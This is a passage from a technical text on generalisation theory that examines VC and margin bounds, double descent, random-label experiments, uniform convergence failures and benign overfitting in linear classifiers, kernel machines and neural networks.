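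For both classifiers, the test error, ‖w‖² and the bound had much the same shape in the second descent. In the first descent, the minimum of the bound was close to the minimum of the test error for least squares, though this was harder to see for the support vector machine. Lee and Cherkassky report similar results for other data, including photographs of cats and automobiles.

Their account also explains why more training data can make a least-squares classifier worse. The classifier's threshold is at N = n, so a model with 800 features is well past the peak when trained on 400 images and exactly at the peak when trained on 800. Doubling the data can therefore raise ‖w‖² enough to increase the error. When they fixed the number of features at 500 or 1,500 and varied the number of training images, the computed curves again matched the test error closely.

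### Wrong labels

Lee and Cherkassky then corrupted some of the training labels. The support vector machine, which had shown no visible first descent with clean labels, now showed both descents. Its threshold moved to a larger number of features because separating the classes now required more support vectors. The threshold for least squares stayed near 800 features at every noise level, as expected from the number of equations.

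Noise also changed which descent ended lower. For both classifiers, the large models at the end of the second descent made more test errors than the best model of the first. Fitting wrong labels lengthens w, so the estimate of h rises and the second descent flattens. Models below the threshold can leave some wrong labels unfitted.

This result limits the common reading of double descent as a reason to make models as large as possible. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better. Lee and Cherkassky suspect that the second descent has looked superior in other studies because researchers usually use large datasets with clean labels, for which h/n is small.

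### Networks that learn their features

In a network, training changes the hidden units as well as the output weights, and nobody has a formula for the VC dimension h that accounts for how training works. Lee and Cherkassky suggest that the squared norm of the output weights alone approximates h when the training error is almost zero. This hypothesis covers only the second descent.

They trained networks with one hidden layer on 200 images of the same two digits for 6,000 epochs. As the number of hidden units grew, the squared norm of the output weights fell, and the computed bound stayed close to the test error. Training for more epochs slightly raised the norm and slightly lowered the training error. An appendix extends the comparison to networks with two hidden layers and to LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, in which they varied the width of the last hidden layer. The bound again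 followed the test error.

This agreement is the evidence for the hypothesis, since no theorem connects the network's output weights to its VC dimension. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into the hidden units and halving the output weights leaves the classifier unchanged but divides the estimate's ‖w‖² by four. These networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the hidden values, but it usually has learned scale factors that allow the same exchange. The margin theorem also assumes that the features do not depend on the labels, but training fits these networks' features to the labels.

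### One case with different constants

The close match between bound and test error depends on the constants a₁ and a₂. The theory supports a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 2, which cover the worst case. Lee and Cherkassky set both to 1 for clean data, arguing that the worst-case values make the bound far too loose for real data.

Suppose a linear classifier on 2,000 features has ‖w‖² = 3.3, so the estimate of h is 4.3. With n = 800 and Lee and Cherkassky's choice of η = 4/√n (about 0.14), the formula gives the following figures.

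| Constants | Value of the bound |
|---|---|
| a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1, without the term in η | 3.3% |
| a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 | 3.8% |
| a₁ = 3, a₂ = 1 | 11.3% |
| a₁ = 4, a₂ = 2 | 16.5% |

The first row is Lee and Cherkassky's simplified formula for the second descent. The worst-case constants make the bound more than four times as large as it is with constants of 1 and 1. With the smaller constants, however, the bound is not always an upper limit, and it fell below the observed error in both descents when 5 per cent of the labels were corrupted. Lee and Cherkassky then changed a₁ to 3, which gave a good match at several levels of label noise and pixel noise.

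Lee and Cherkassky defend this by saying that the worst-case constants rest on pessimistic assumptions about the data. That is true, and a formula with adjusted constants can usefully model an error curve. But a bound holds for an unknown distribution only because it allows for the worst one. Choosing the constants by comparing the formula with test errors removes any guarantee about those errors.

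### The class behind the estimate

Lee and Cherkassky also write that the VC dimension "certainly depends on SGD algorithm". SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. VC dimension is defined for a class of classifiers, so the remark makes sense if the class consists of the classifiers that SGD might return, which may not include all those the network can represent.

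In the experiment, least squares with more than 800 features can fit any labels on the 800 training images, provided that the images' feature vectors are linearly independent. The classifiers it might return therefore shatter the training set, so their VC dimension is at least 800. With h = n = 800, the formula gives a bound slightly above 1 even when both constants are set to 1.

To get h down to 4.3, one has to consider only classifiers with a short w, and the length of w is known only after training. This is the problem of data-dependent classes again, and the same repair works. If the feature vectors lie in a ball of radius 1 around the origin, the Rademacher bound for a classifier without an offset is

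2√(3.3/800) + √(ln(20)/1,600) ≈ 0.17

with 95 per cent confidence, before the small extra charge for choosing the limit on ‖w‖ after training. That would be a legitimate guarantee of about 17 per cent, and it happens to be close to the worst-case VC figure. It is much weaker than the 3.8 per cent from constants of 1 and 1, but a short weight vector would still mean something if the radius were 1.

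### Whether the points lie in a unit ball

The radius is a more serious problem. The margin theorem limits h by R²‖w‖². Lee and Cherkassky drop R² because they rescale each feature to the range from −1 to 1, which they say is meant to put the training points inside a sphere of radius 1. This works for a single feature, but with N features, a point whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 lies √N from the origin, which is about 45 for 2,000 features.

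If the rescaling makes every feature run from exactly −1 to exactly 1 over the training images, the images cannot fit in a unit ball for most of the models in the second descent. The two images at the ends of a feature's range are at least 2 apart, so they fit only as opposite ends of a diameter, and they must then agree on every other feature. Since this holds for every feature, the centre of the ball must be the origin, and an image that reaches 1 or −1 in one feature must be 0 in all the others. N features therefore require 2N different images, so 800 images allow at most 400 features.

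The actual radius depends on how widely the values spread within their range. R² is at least the sum of the variances of the features. If each of 2,000 features had a standard deviation of only 0.1, R² would be at least 20, and the limit on h in the example with ‖w‖² = 3.3 would rise from 4.3 to at least 67. The formula with both constants at 1 would then give about 30 per cent, and the worst-case constants would give a bound above 100 per cent.

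Leaving out R² also affects the shape of the curve. Suppose we copy every feature, so that N doubles. The minimum-norm solution splits each weight equally between the two copies, which leaves the classifier unchanged but halves ‖w‖². The estimate of h without R² therefore falls, whereas R²‖w‖² stays the same because R² doubles.

The coin-toss example shows how badly this can go wrong. Its features are all between −1 and 1, as the rescaling requires, but its labels are random, so every classifier has a true error of 50 per cent. The table is for 800 examples, with both constants set to 1.

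| Features | ‖w‖² | Bound if R = 1 | R²‖w‖² with R² = N | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 8.0 | 6.6% | 7,200 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 2.2% | 1,600 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 1.9% | 1,333 | 50% |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 1.5% | 889 | 50% |

When the radius R is set to 1, the supposed bound on the error falls towards zero. The constants do not explain this, because even their worst-case values give a bound of only 8 per cent for 2,000 features. With the correct radius, R²‖w‖² is never less than the number of examples, and the VC bound gives no guarantee, as it should.

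Lee and Cherkassky's experiments therefore support a narrower claim than their paper makes. On several real datasets, the norm of the weights rises and falls with the test error, and the two peak in the same place. That could make the norm a useful guide for choosing a model's size, much as R/γ helped Burges to choose the width of a kernel. Some of the fall in ‖w‖² comes from spreading the weight over more features, but probably not all of it, since the norm in Belkin's one-dimensional example fell by a factor of four even after scaling by √N. However, the norm can also fall while the test error stays the same, as it does with coin-toss labels, and the curves match in height because of an unjustified radius and adjustable constants.

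### Other explanations of the second descent

The disagreement is partly about which measure of capacity to plot on the horizontal axis. Belkin and his co-authors use the number of parameters, while Lee and Cherkassky would use the VC dimension h and obtain a curve that turns back at the threshold. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar also call for rethinking parameter counting in *A U-turn on Double Descent*.

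Oneto and colleagues keep the established theory but use algorithmic stability instead of measuring the complexity of the class. Stability is the average change in a classifier's loss on a training example when a different example replaces it in training. This change is large for a method that merely memorises its data. In their polynomial example, the stability measure improved again beyond the threshold, and choosing the degree with a bound based on it gave 16, the minimum of the second descent. They found the same pattern on 10,000 MNIST digits with random ReLU features. An advantage of stability over Lee and Cherkassky's estimate is that it does not depend on the scale of the features or on treating a norm as a VC dimension.

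Wilson measures how many directions in parameter space the data firmly determine. This "effective dimensionality" rises up to the threshold and then falls, both in a linear model and in an 18-layer network that Wilson trained on photographs. Beyond the threshold, Wilson argues, larger models can also have shorter compressed descriptions, and some long-established bounds depend on that length instead of the size of the class. Wilson rejects both VC dimension and fat-shattering dimension as explanations because they penalise a class for its ability to fit noise. This is right for VC dimension but too sweeping for the fat-shattering dimension of linear classifiers, since R²/γ² depends on the margin found in training and can be far lower for real labels than for random ones.

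Even with a correct radius, such bounds would have limits. In *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, Bartlett and Long (2021) studied the minimum-norm solution in linear regression with more parameters than examples. They showed that any bound of a type commonly proved in learning theory must sometimes be very loose for this solution. Double descent in Lee and Cherkassky's experiments is also clearest with minimum-norm least squares, although they use it for classification.

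## Whether margins explain why overparameterised networks generalise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the same networks on correct labels and on random labels, and the networks fitted both. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in ten classes) for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) or other explicit regularisation.

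| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0.0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

All four networks reached zero training error with the true labels. A larger Inception network, trained on the 1.28 million ImageNet images with random labels from a thousand classes, fitted 95.2 per cent of those labels. When trained on the true labels without regularisation, it classified 59.8 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

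### What random labels rule out

The training error, the VC dimension h and the number of examples n are the same or nearly the same for true and random labels, so the VC bound is also nearly the same for both. With random labels, the error on new examples is 90 per cent. A valid bound must be at least that high for random labels, so it cannot be much lower for the true labels. Better constants therefore could not make the bound explain a test error of 14 per cent on the true labels.

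The VC dimension h must be very large. A class with h below n/2 can produce at most half of the 2ⁿ labellings of n points. So if a network can fit most random labellings in a two-class version of the experiment, its h is at least n/2. The capacity term is about 1.09 when h = n/2.

Estimates from the architecture are higher still. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows roughly like the number of weights times the number of layers. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) state that the resulting bound is of order depth × width/√n. For five layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 training images, this is about 21, ignoring constants.

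Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. The construction projects the points onto a line where no two coincide and sorts them. Each hidden unit switches on just before a different point, so it outputs zero at all earlier ones. Setting the output weights in order, from the first point to the last, then fits each label without changing the network's output at earlier points.

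In the experiment, gradient descent fits random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this counts against the idea that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of this class. If the reachable part were simple, training error would be close to true error even for random labels, where true error is high, so training would fail to fit them.

Margins pass this test because they depend on the labels. By the argument of the coin-tossing proof, a hyperplane through the origin that fits random labels on n points typically has a margin γ of at most about R/√n. R²/γ² is then at least about n, which makes the margin bound uninformative, as it should be for random labels. Real labels may allow a much wider margin on the same points, which for 50,000 images means a margin well above R/224.

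Zhang and colleagues report a result that is awkward for norm-based explanations of generalisation. They fitted the MNIST digits exactly with a kernel machine and got a test error of 1.2 per cent and a minimum norm of about 220. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the error fell to 0.6 per cent but the norm rose to 390. Preprocessing changes the feature space, so a fair comparison also needs the radius, which they do not report. If both machines used a Gaussian kernel, every point lies at distance 1 from the origin in both spaces, and the radius cannot account for the difference. With 60,000 examples, 2R‖w‖/√n would then be 1.8 without preprocessing and 3.2 with it. Both values exceed 1, the highest possible error rate, so the Rademacher bound explains neither error.

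### A margin bound for deep networks

A deep network has no single weight vector whose length could measure its capacity. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, instead use the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. Since ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, the product of the spectral norms limits how fast the output can change as the input changes.

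With several classes, the network has one output for each class and chooses the largest. In this section the output margin of a training point is the output for its correct class minus the largest of the others. Let μ be the fraction of training points with an output margin of at most γ. For a ReLU network without bias terms, with probability at least 1 − η,

true error ≤ μ + a term of order R·S·ln(W)/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/η)/n)

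where W is the largest width of any layer, and constants and some logarithms are left out. The spectral complexity S is

S = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) · [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

Here sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i. To get bᵢ, take the vector of incoming weights of each unit in the layer and add up the lengths of these vectors. (The full theorem measures bᵢ from a reference matrix chosen in advance, which can be zero.)

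A single layer with one output has one weight vector w, so s₁, b₁ and S all equal ‖w‖. Apart from the logarithm, the main term is then R‖w‖/(γ√n), the same as in the linear bound. For deeper networks, the product of spectral norms replaces ‖w‖, and the second factor corrects for the number and shape of the layers.

Bartlett and colleagues prove the bound by replacing each layer's weight matrix with one from a finite list. The error this causes in one layer grows through the later layers by a factor of at most the product of their spectral norms. They choose the lists so that the total error at the output stays small, then count the combinations to obtain a covering number for the whole network. A Rademacher complexity argument converts this covering number into the bound.

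Dividing the margin by S serves the same purpose as Lyu and Li's normalisation. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that without this division, scaling up the weights could make the bound arbitrarily small. Doubling every weight multiplies both S and the output margins by 2^L, so S/γ stays the same.

A large output margin relative to the product of spectral norms also guarantees a minimum distance from the decision boundary, because moving the input a distance δ changes the output margin by at most 2δ times that product. When Bartlett and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 images, the predicted label changed for 5.86 per cent of the 100 images with the lowest normalised margins, but only 0.04 per cent at high margins.

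### True and random labels compared

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels, using stochastic gradient descent without regularisation. The raw output margins had similar distributions in both cases. After they divided the margins by the spectral complexity and the size of the data, those for random labels were clearly closer to zero.

Ranking the datasets by normalised margin also gave plausible results. The margins were far larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, and with random labels MNIST's margins fell to slightly below those for randomly labelled CIFAR-10. The weights kept growing during training, but the distribution of normalised margins stabilised.

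The comparison is less convincing for CIFAR-100, which divides the same kind of small photographs into a hundred classes. Its margins with true labels were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues connect this with the high test error on CIFAR-100, but its true labels can still be learned, unlike random ones. A small normalised margin therefore does not distinguish labels that are hard to learn from labels that are impossible to learn.

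Their plots compare margins but do not supply a useful guarantee, and a small calculation suggests why. Suppose a network has three layers, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and the weight vectors within each layer are perpendicular and of length 1. Every spectral norm is then 1, but every bᵢ is 1,000, so S is about 5,200. With R = 1 and 50,000 examples, R·S/√n is 23. The output has length at most 1, so no output margin can exceed √2. The main term of the bound is therefore at least 16 before the logarithm, while an error rate can never exceed 1.

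### Margins as predictors of test error

A bound that is far too high could still rank networks correctly, as the VC bound did for Burges's kernels. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) tested this for the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error. It measured the distances of training points from the decision boundary at several layers, normalised them, and combined their logarithms. The result correlated very strongly with the gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) trained a hundred convolutional networks from initial weights of different sizes. Those with larger normalised margins over the whole training set had lower test error.

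In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) set a harder test than the 2018 study. They object that the earlier study did not vary depth, compared networks with very different training errors, and fitted some parameters of its predictor to the networks themselves. Their main experiment used 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of seven choices, such as depth, width, batch size and optimiser, with three settings for each. They stopped training every network at the same loss, and nearly all had a training error below 1 per cent.

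For each measure, they compared pairs of networks and computed Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the predicted order minus the share in the reverse order. A positive value means that networks with a higher value of the measure tend to have a larger gap, as the theory predicts. The last two columns give the results for networks that differed only in depth, or only in the rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training.

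| Measure | All networks | Depth alone | Dropout alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.91 | 0.00 |
| 1/(output margin) | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.59 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Sharpness | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

The output margin, taken at the tenth percentile of the training points, ordered about 56 per cent of pairs of networks correctly, little better than chance. This is a severe test, because stopping training at a fixed loss limits how much the raw margins can differ. The spectral bound, similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues, ordered only about 23 per cent of pairs correctly, because it usually gave the better network the higher complexity.

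The path norm, which adds up products of weights along every route from input to output, did considerably better. The best measure in the table was sharpness, which is high when small changes to the weights spoil the fit to the training data. So some norms are informative about test error, but the one in the best-known margin bound correlates with it in the wrong direction.

Later studies weaken the case for every measure of this kind. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures using many separate comparisons rather than averages. Each measure had at least one setting in which it always wrongly predicted whether generalisation would improve or worsen. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile.

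Another way to test the margin account is to train for a low R²/γ² directly. Jimeno Yepes (2022), in *Hyperplane bounds for neural feature mappings*, treats the last layer of a network as a hyperplane with weight vector w and the rest as a learned feature map z. The loss adds the penalty

α‖w‖² + β Σ ‖z(xᵢ)‖²

Penalising only ‖w‖ would be pointless, since the network could shrink w and enlarge its features without changing the classifier. With a penalty on the features as well, the smallest total penalty over all such rescalings is proportional to ‖w‖√(Σ‖z(xᵢ)‖²). When the n points have similar lengths, this product is close to √n·R‖w‖, so for a fixed training set a lower penalty means a lower R‖w‖. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method improved accuracy strongly for small training sets and less for large ones. This is consistent with reduced capacity, though many other regularisers also help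 most when data are scarce.

### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter found that margin bounds for networks can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until 99 per cent of the training images had an output margin of at least 10. As the number of training images n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68, mainly because the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The effect was strongest with very small batches and weaker with larger ones.

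They blame uniform convergence, the principle behind the VC bound and the margin bounds for networks. Uniform convergence requires training error to be close to true error for every classifier in a class at once. Their main example is a linear classifier, which makes the failure easy to follow.

Each example has two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so it reveals the label. The noise part z has d coordinates, each normally distributed with variance 32/d, and is independent of the label. Its squared length is close to 32. Starting from zero, one gradient step of size 1 adds up the vectors yᵢxᵢ and gives

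w = (2nu, Σ yᵢzᵢ)

Let n be 10,000 and d be 10 million. The value of y(w·x) then has these sizes:

| Point | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The noise contribution is large at a training example because w contains that example's own noise vector. At a new example it is small, because the new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to all those in w. The classifier makes no training errors and misclassifies about one new example in 25,000.

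The problem comes from the last row. Reversing the noise in every training example while keeping the labels produces a "bad" dataset in which the classifier misclassifies every example. Since z and −z are equally likely, the bad dataset is as probable as the original.

A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction η of possible samples, but it must exclude the same samples for every classifier. If η is at most ¼, the remaining samples must include some training set and its reversed copy, and the class must still include the classifier trained on the original set. That classifier has a true error near zero but an error of 100 per cent on the copy, so the bound on the difference between the two errors can't be much less than 1. This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that training can return and that have a low true error.

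In the same example, memorising the noise triples the margin but adds a few errors. The hard-margin hyperplane points in nearly the same direction as w and has a margin of about 6/√n, or 0.06. A hyperplane that uses only the signal has a margin of 2/√n, or 0.02, and never makes a mistake. Since R² is about 32, R²/γ² is about 8,900 for 10,000 examples, so Vapnik's leave-one-out bound is about 0.89, even though that bound does not rely on uniform convergence.

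Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained network. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point, even with about 60,000 of them. They conjecture that deep networks often learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points.

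The result has limits, most of which Nagarajan and Kolter state themselves:

- It applies to two-sided bounds, which also limit how far training error can exceed true error. A guarantee needs only the other direction, but the usual proofs deliver both.
- It does not exclude useful bounds for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.
- In the linear example, the signal gets weaker as n grows and the noise has more dimensions than there are examples. The distribution thus changes with n, and the theorem does not describe one fixed problem with ever more data.

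There is no conflict with the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability concerns every distribution, whereas the puzzle about networks is why a particular algorithm generalises on particular data.

### Kernel machines that fit wrong labels

The next objection applies to support vector machines as much as to networks. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) trained kernel machines to zero training error on data with wrong labels. The machines still predicted well, although the norm of their solutions rose sharply.

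In one experiment, the first of 50 coordinates separated two classes almost perfectly. Changing 1 per cent of the labels increased the norm more than tenfold, yet the test error stayed at the lowest level possible for such labels. In another experiment, the classes overlapped so much that the best possible classifier would have an error of 15.9 per cent, and the machines that fitted every label came within 5 per cent of the optimum. On MNIST, they still performed well above chance with 80 per cent of the labels corrupted.

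Belkin and colleagues also prove that the norm has to grow. For a Gaussian kernel on d-dimensional data with noisy labels, any function f that makes no training errors and has yf(x) above a fixed positive level on a fixed share of the points satisfies, with high probability,

‖f‖ > A·exp(B·n^(1/d))

for some constants A and B. If the norm were smaller, the fat-shattering dimension would be small enough to keep training loss close to expected loss. Label noise keeps the expected loss above zero, so the training loss could not be zero. The theorem covers the hard-margin support vector machine, for which yf(x) is at least 1 at every training point. Bounds that grow like a power of the norm then tend to infinity as data accumulate.

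The growth is fast only in low dimensions. With d = 50, n^(1/d) rises from 1.20 to 1.32 as n goes from 10,000 to a million. So at realistic sample sizes, the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

A soft margin avoids part of the problem because it can leave the wrong labels unfitted and keep w short, and margin bounds then apply in the usual way. But this does not explain why machines that fit the wrong labels do almost as well. A bound that explained this would have to be very precise. If the best possible error is 40 per cent, an informative bound for two classes has to lie between 40 and 50 per cent, even though the training error is zero.

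The choice of kernel strongly affected how easily training fitted noise. On MNIST, a machine with the Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖/σ) needed 4 passes through the data to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones. With the smoother Gaussian kernel, it needed 20 and 873. The two kernels nevertheless had very similar test errors, so how quickly a machine fits noise is a poor guide to its error on real labels.

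### Benign overfitting

Researchers call it benign overfitting when a classifier fits wrong labels and still has a low error on new examples. Braun and colleagues describe the data model that most of the work on linear maximum-margin classifiers uses, beginning with several papers from 2021. Each point is

x = yμ + z

where μ is a fixed signal vector and z is random noise in many dimensions. Training sees the label y with its sign reversed with probability ρ, which is below ½.

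Suppose z has d independent coordinates with variance 1, and d is far larger than n. The points are then nearly perpendicular, all of them are support vectors, and the maximum-margin w is close to the sum of the vectors xᵢ multiplied by their observed labels. In that sum, the signals add up to (1 − 2ρ)nμ, because the terms with wrong labels cancel some of the terms with right ones. The noise vectors have random signs, so their sum has length only about √(nd).

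With n = 100, d = 1,000,000, ρ = 0.1 and ‖μ‖ = 20, the signal contributes 0.8 × 100 × 400 = 32,000 to w·x at a new point, and the noise varies by about 10,000. The classifier therefore mislabels only about one new point in a thousand. At a training point with a wrong label, the signal still contributes 32,000 towards the correct class, but the point's own noise vector contributes about a million towards the wrong one, so the classifier fits the wrong label too.

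Ignoring constants, this requires the signal to lie in a certain range:

√(d/n) < ‖μ‖² < d/n

If the signal is weaker than this range, the accumulated noise hides it at new points. If it is stronger, a point's own noise can't override it, and this simple argument no longer shows that the classifier fits wrong labels. The range is wide only when d is much larger than n. The noise also has to be spread over many directions, so that memorising one point almost never affects the prediction for another. In few dimensions, a wrongly labelled point has close neighbours, and fitting it spoils their predictions.

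The margin reflects almost none of this. In the example, R² is about a million and γ² about 10,250, so R²/γ² is about 98. With random labels it would be about 100, the number of examples. The margin bound is useless in both cases, though the true error is about 0.1 per cent in the example and 50 per cent with random labels. Maximising the margin produces a good classifier here, but the width of the margin cannot be the reason, because most of it comes from memorised noise.

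### Established theory without VC dimension

Wilson, whose 2025 paper also discusses double descent, argues that none of these effects needs a new theory, because a learner can use a very flexible class of functions and still prefer the simple ones. Wilson's example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that increases with the degree of each term. It follows simple data closely and can also fit noise, as Zhang's networks do.

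Suitable bounds have existed for decades. Choose a code for classifiers before seeing the data, and let K be the number of bits that describe a given classifier. Allow its bound to fail with probability η/2^K, much as the grid of margins divides η among its entries. Then, with probability at least 1 − η, every classifier satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √{ [K ln 2 + ln(1/η)] / 2n }

The number of parameters does not appear in the compression bound. With 50,000 examples, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a capacity term of 0.26. A network that fits random two-class labels on the same number of examples needs about 50,000 bits, which raises the term to 0.59. The bound therefore passes the random-label test for the same reason a margin bound does, which is that its capacity term depends on the solution and not on the class.

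The description-length bound does less well with noisy labels. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, a classifier that fits them all has to encode which ones are wrong, and this takes at least 0.47 bits per example on average. The capacity term then stays above 0.40 however much data there is, although the error on new labels with the same noise may be close to 0.10. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument also covers bounds that give each classifier its own value, so the description-length bound must fail in their linear example. A classifier that had not memorised the noise would have a short description and a good bound, but training does not return that classifier.

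The same gap affects other successful bounds. Jiang and colleagues note that Dziugaite and Roy obtained bounds below 1 for networks in 2017 by optimising the bound itself. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that such results hold for compressed, randomised or otherwise modified networks. Wilson is right that overparameterisation does not contradict learning theory, but the established bounds often leave much of the low test error of an unmodified trained network unexplained. Wilson's defence of these bounds does not rely on margins.

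### Whether gradient descent is needed

In the margin account of networks, gradient descent is important because it leads training towards large margins. The "volume hypothesis" holds that gradient descent may be unnecessary. If most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise, one chosen from them at random should generalise as well as one found by gradient descent. Guess & Check tests this by drawing random weights until a draw fits the training data.

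Experiments with Guess & Check disagree. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, report that Chiang and co-authors found it about as good as gradient descent, while Peleg and Hein found it worse, most clearly for wide networks. Alexander and colleagues studied the question mathematically for matrix factorisation, a simplified network that has to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from too few measurements. They proved two results that point in opposite directions:

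- As the width grows, Guess & Check gets worse, until it does no better than random weights that ignore the data. This holds for linear units and for others whose output changes sign with their input.
- As the depth grows, Guess & Check gets better and approaches a perfect reconstruction. The proof assumes linear units and normally distributed weights, rescaled so that the product of the layers has length 1.

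In the experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth. Wide networks of this kind therefore need the implicit bias of gradient descent, though deep ones may not. The task has no classes and no margin, so the results do not test the margin account directly.

Even if Guess & Check succeeded, margins could still matter without any algorithm having to maximise them. A hyperplane through the origin with margin γ still separates the data after tilting by any angle below γ/R. Wide-margin solutions are therefore surrounded by many others that fit, and random draws will tend to land in these regions.

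When training does maximise a margin, the choice of norm can determine whether overfitting is benign. In one comparison of gradient descent with idealised Muon, Braun and colleagues used 100 training matrices, 45 per cent of which had wrong labels. Each matrix contained a signal common to all of them and a "shortcut", a pattern of its own that helps only to memorise its label. In one version, all the shortcuts shared a direction, as if each image had one altered pixel, always in the same column. In the other, they pointed in many directions.

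When the shortcuts shared a direction, idealised Muon classified new examples almost perfectly, while gradient descent was close to chance. Muon gives every direction in its update the same size, which keeps the combined shortcut from overwhelming the signal. When the shortcuts were dispersed, gradient descent did better, because Muon then strengthens a hundred separate memorised directions. Both methods fitted all the training labels, and each approaches the maximum margin in its own norm. Predicting test error therefore requires knowing how well the norm suits the structure of the data, not just that training maximises a margin.
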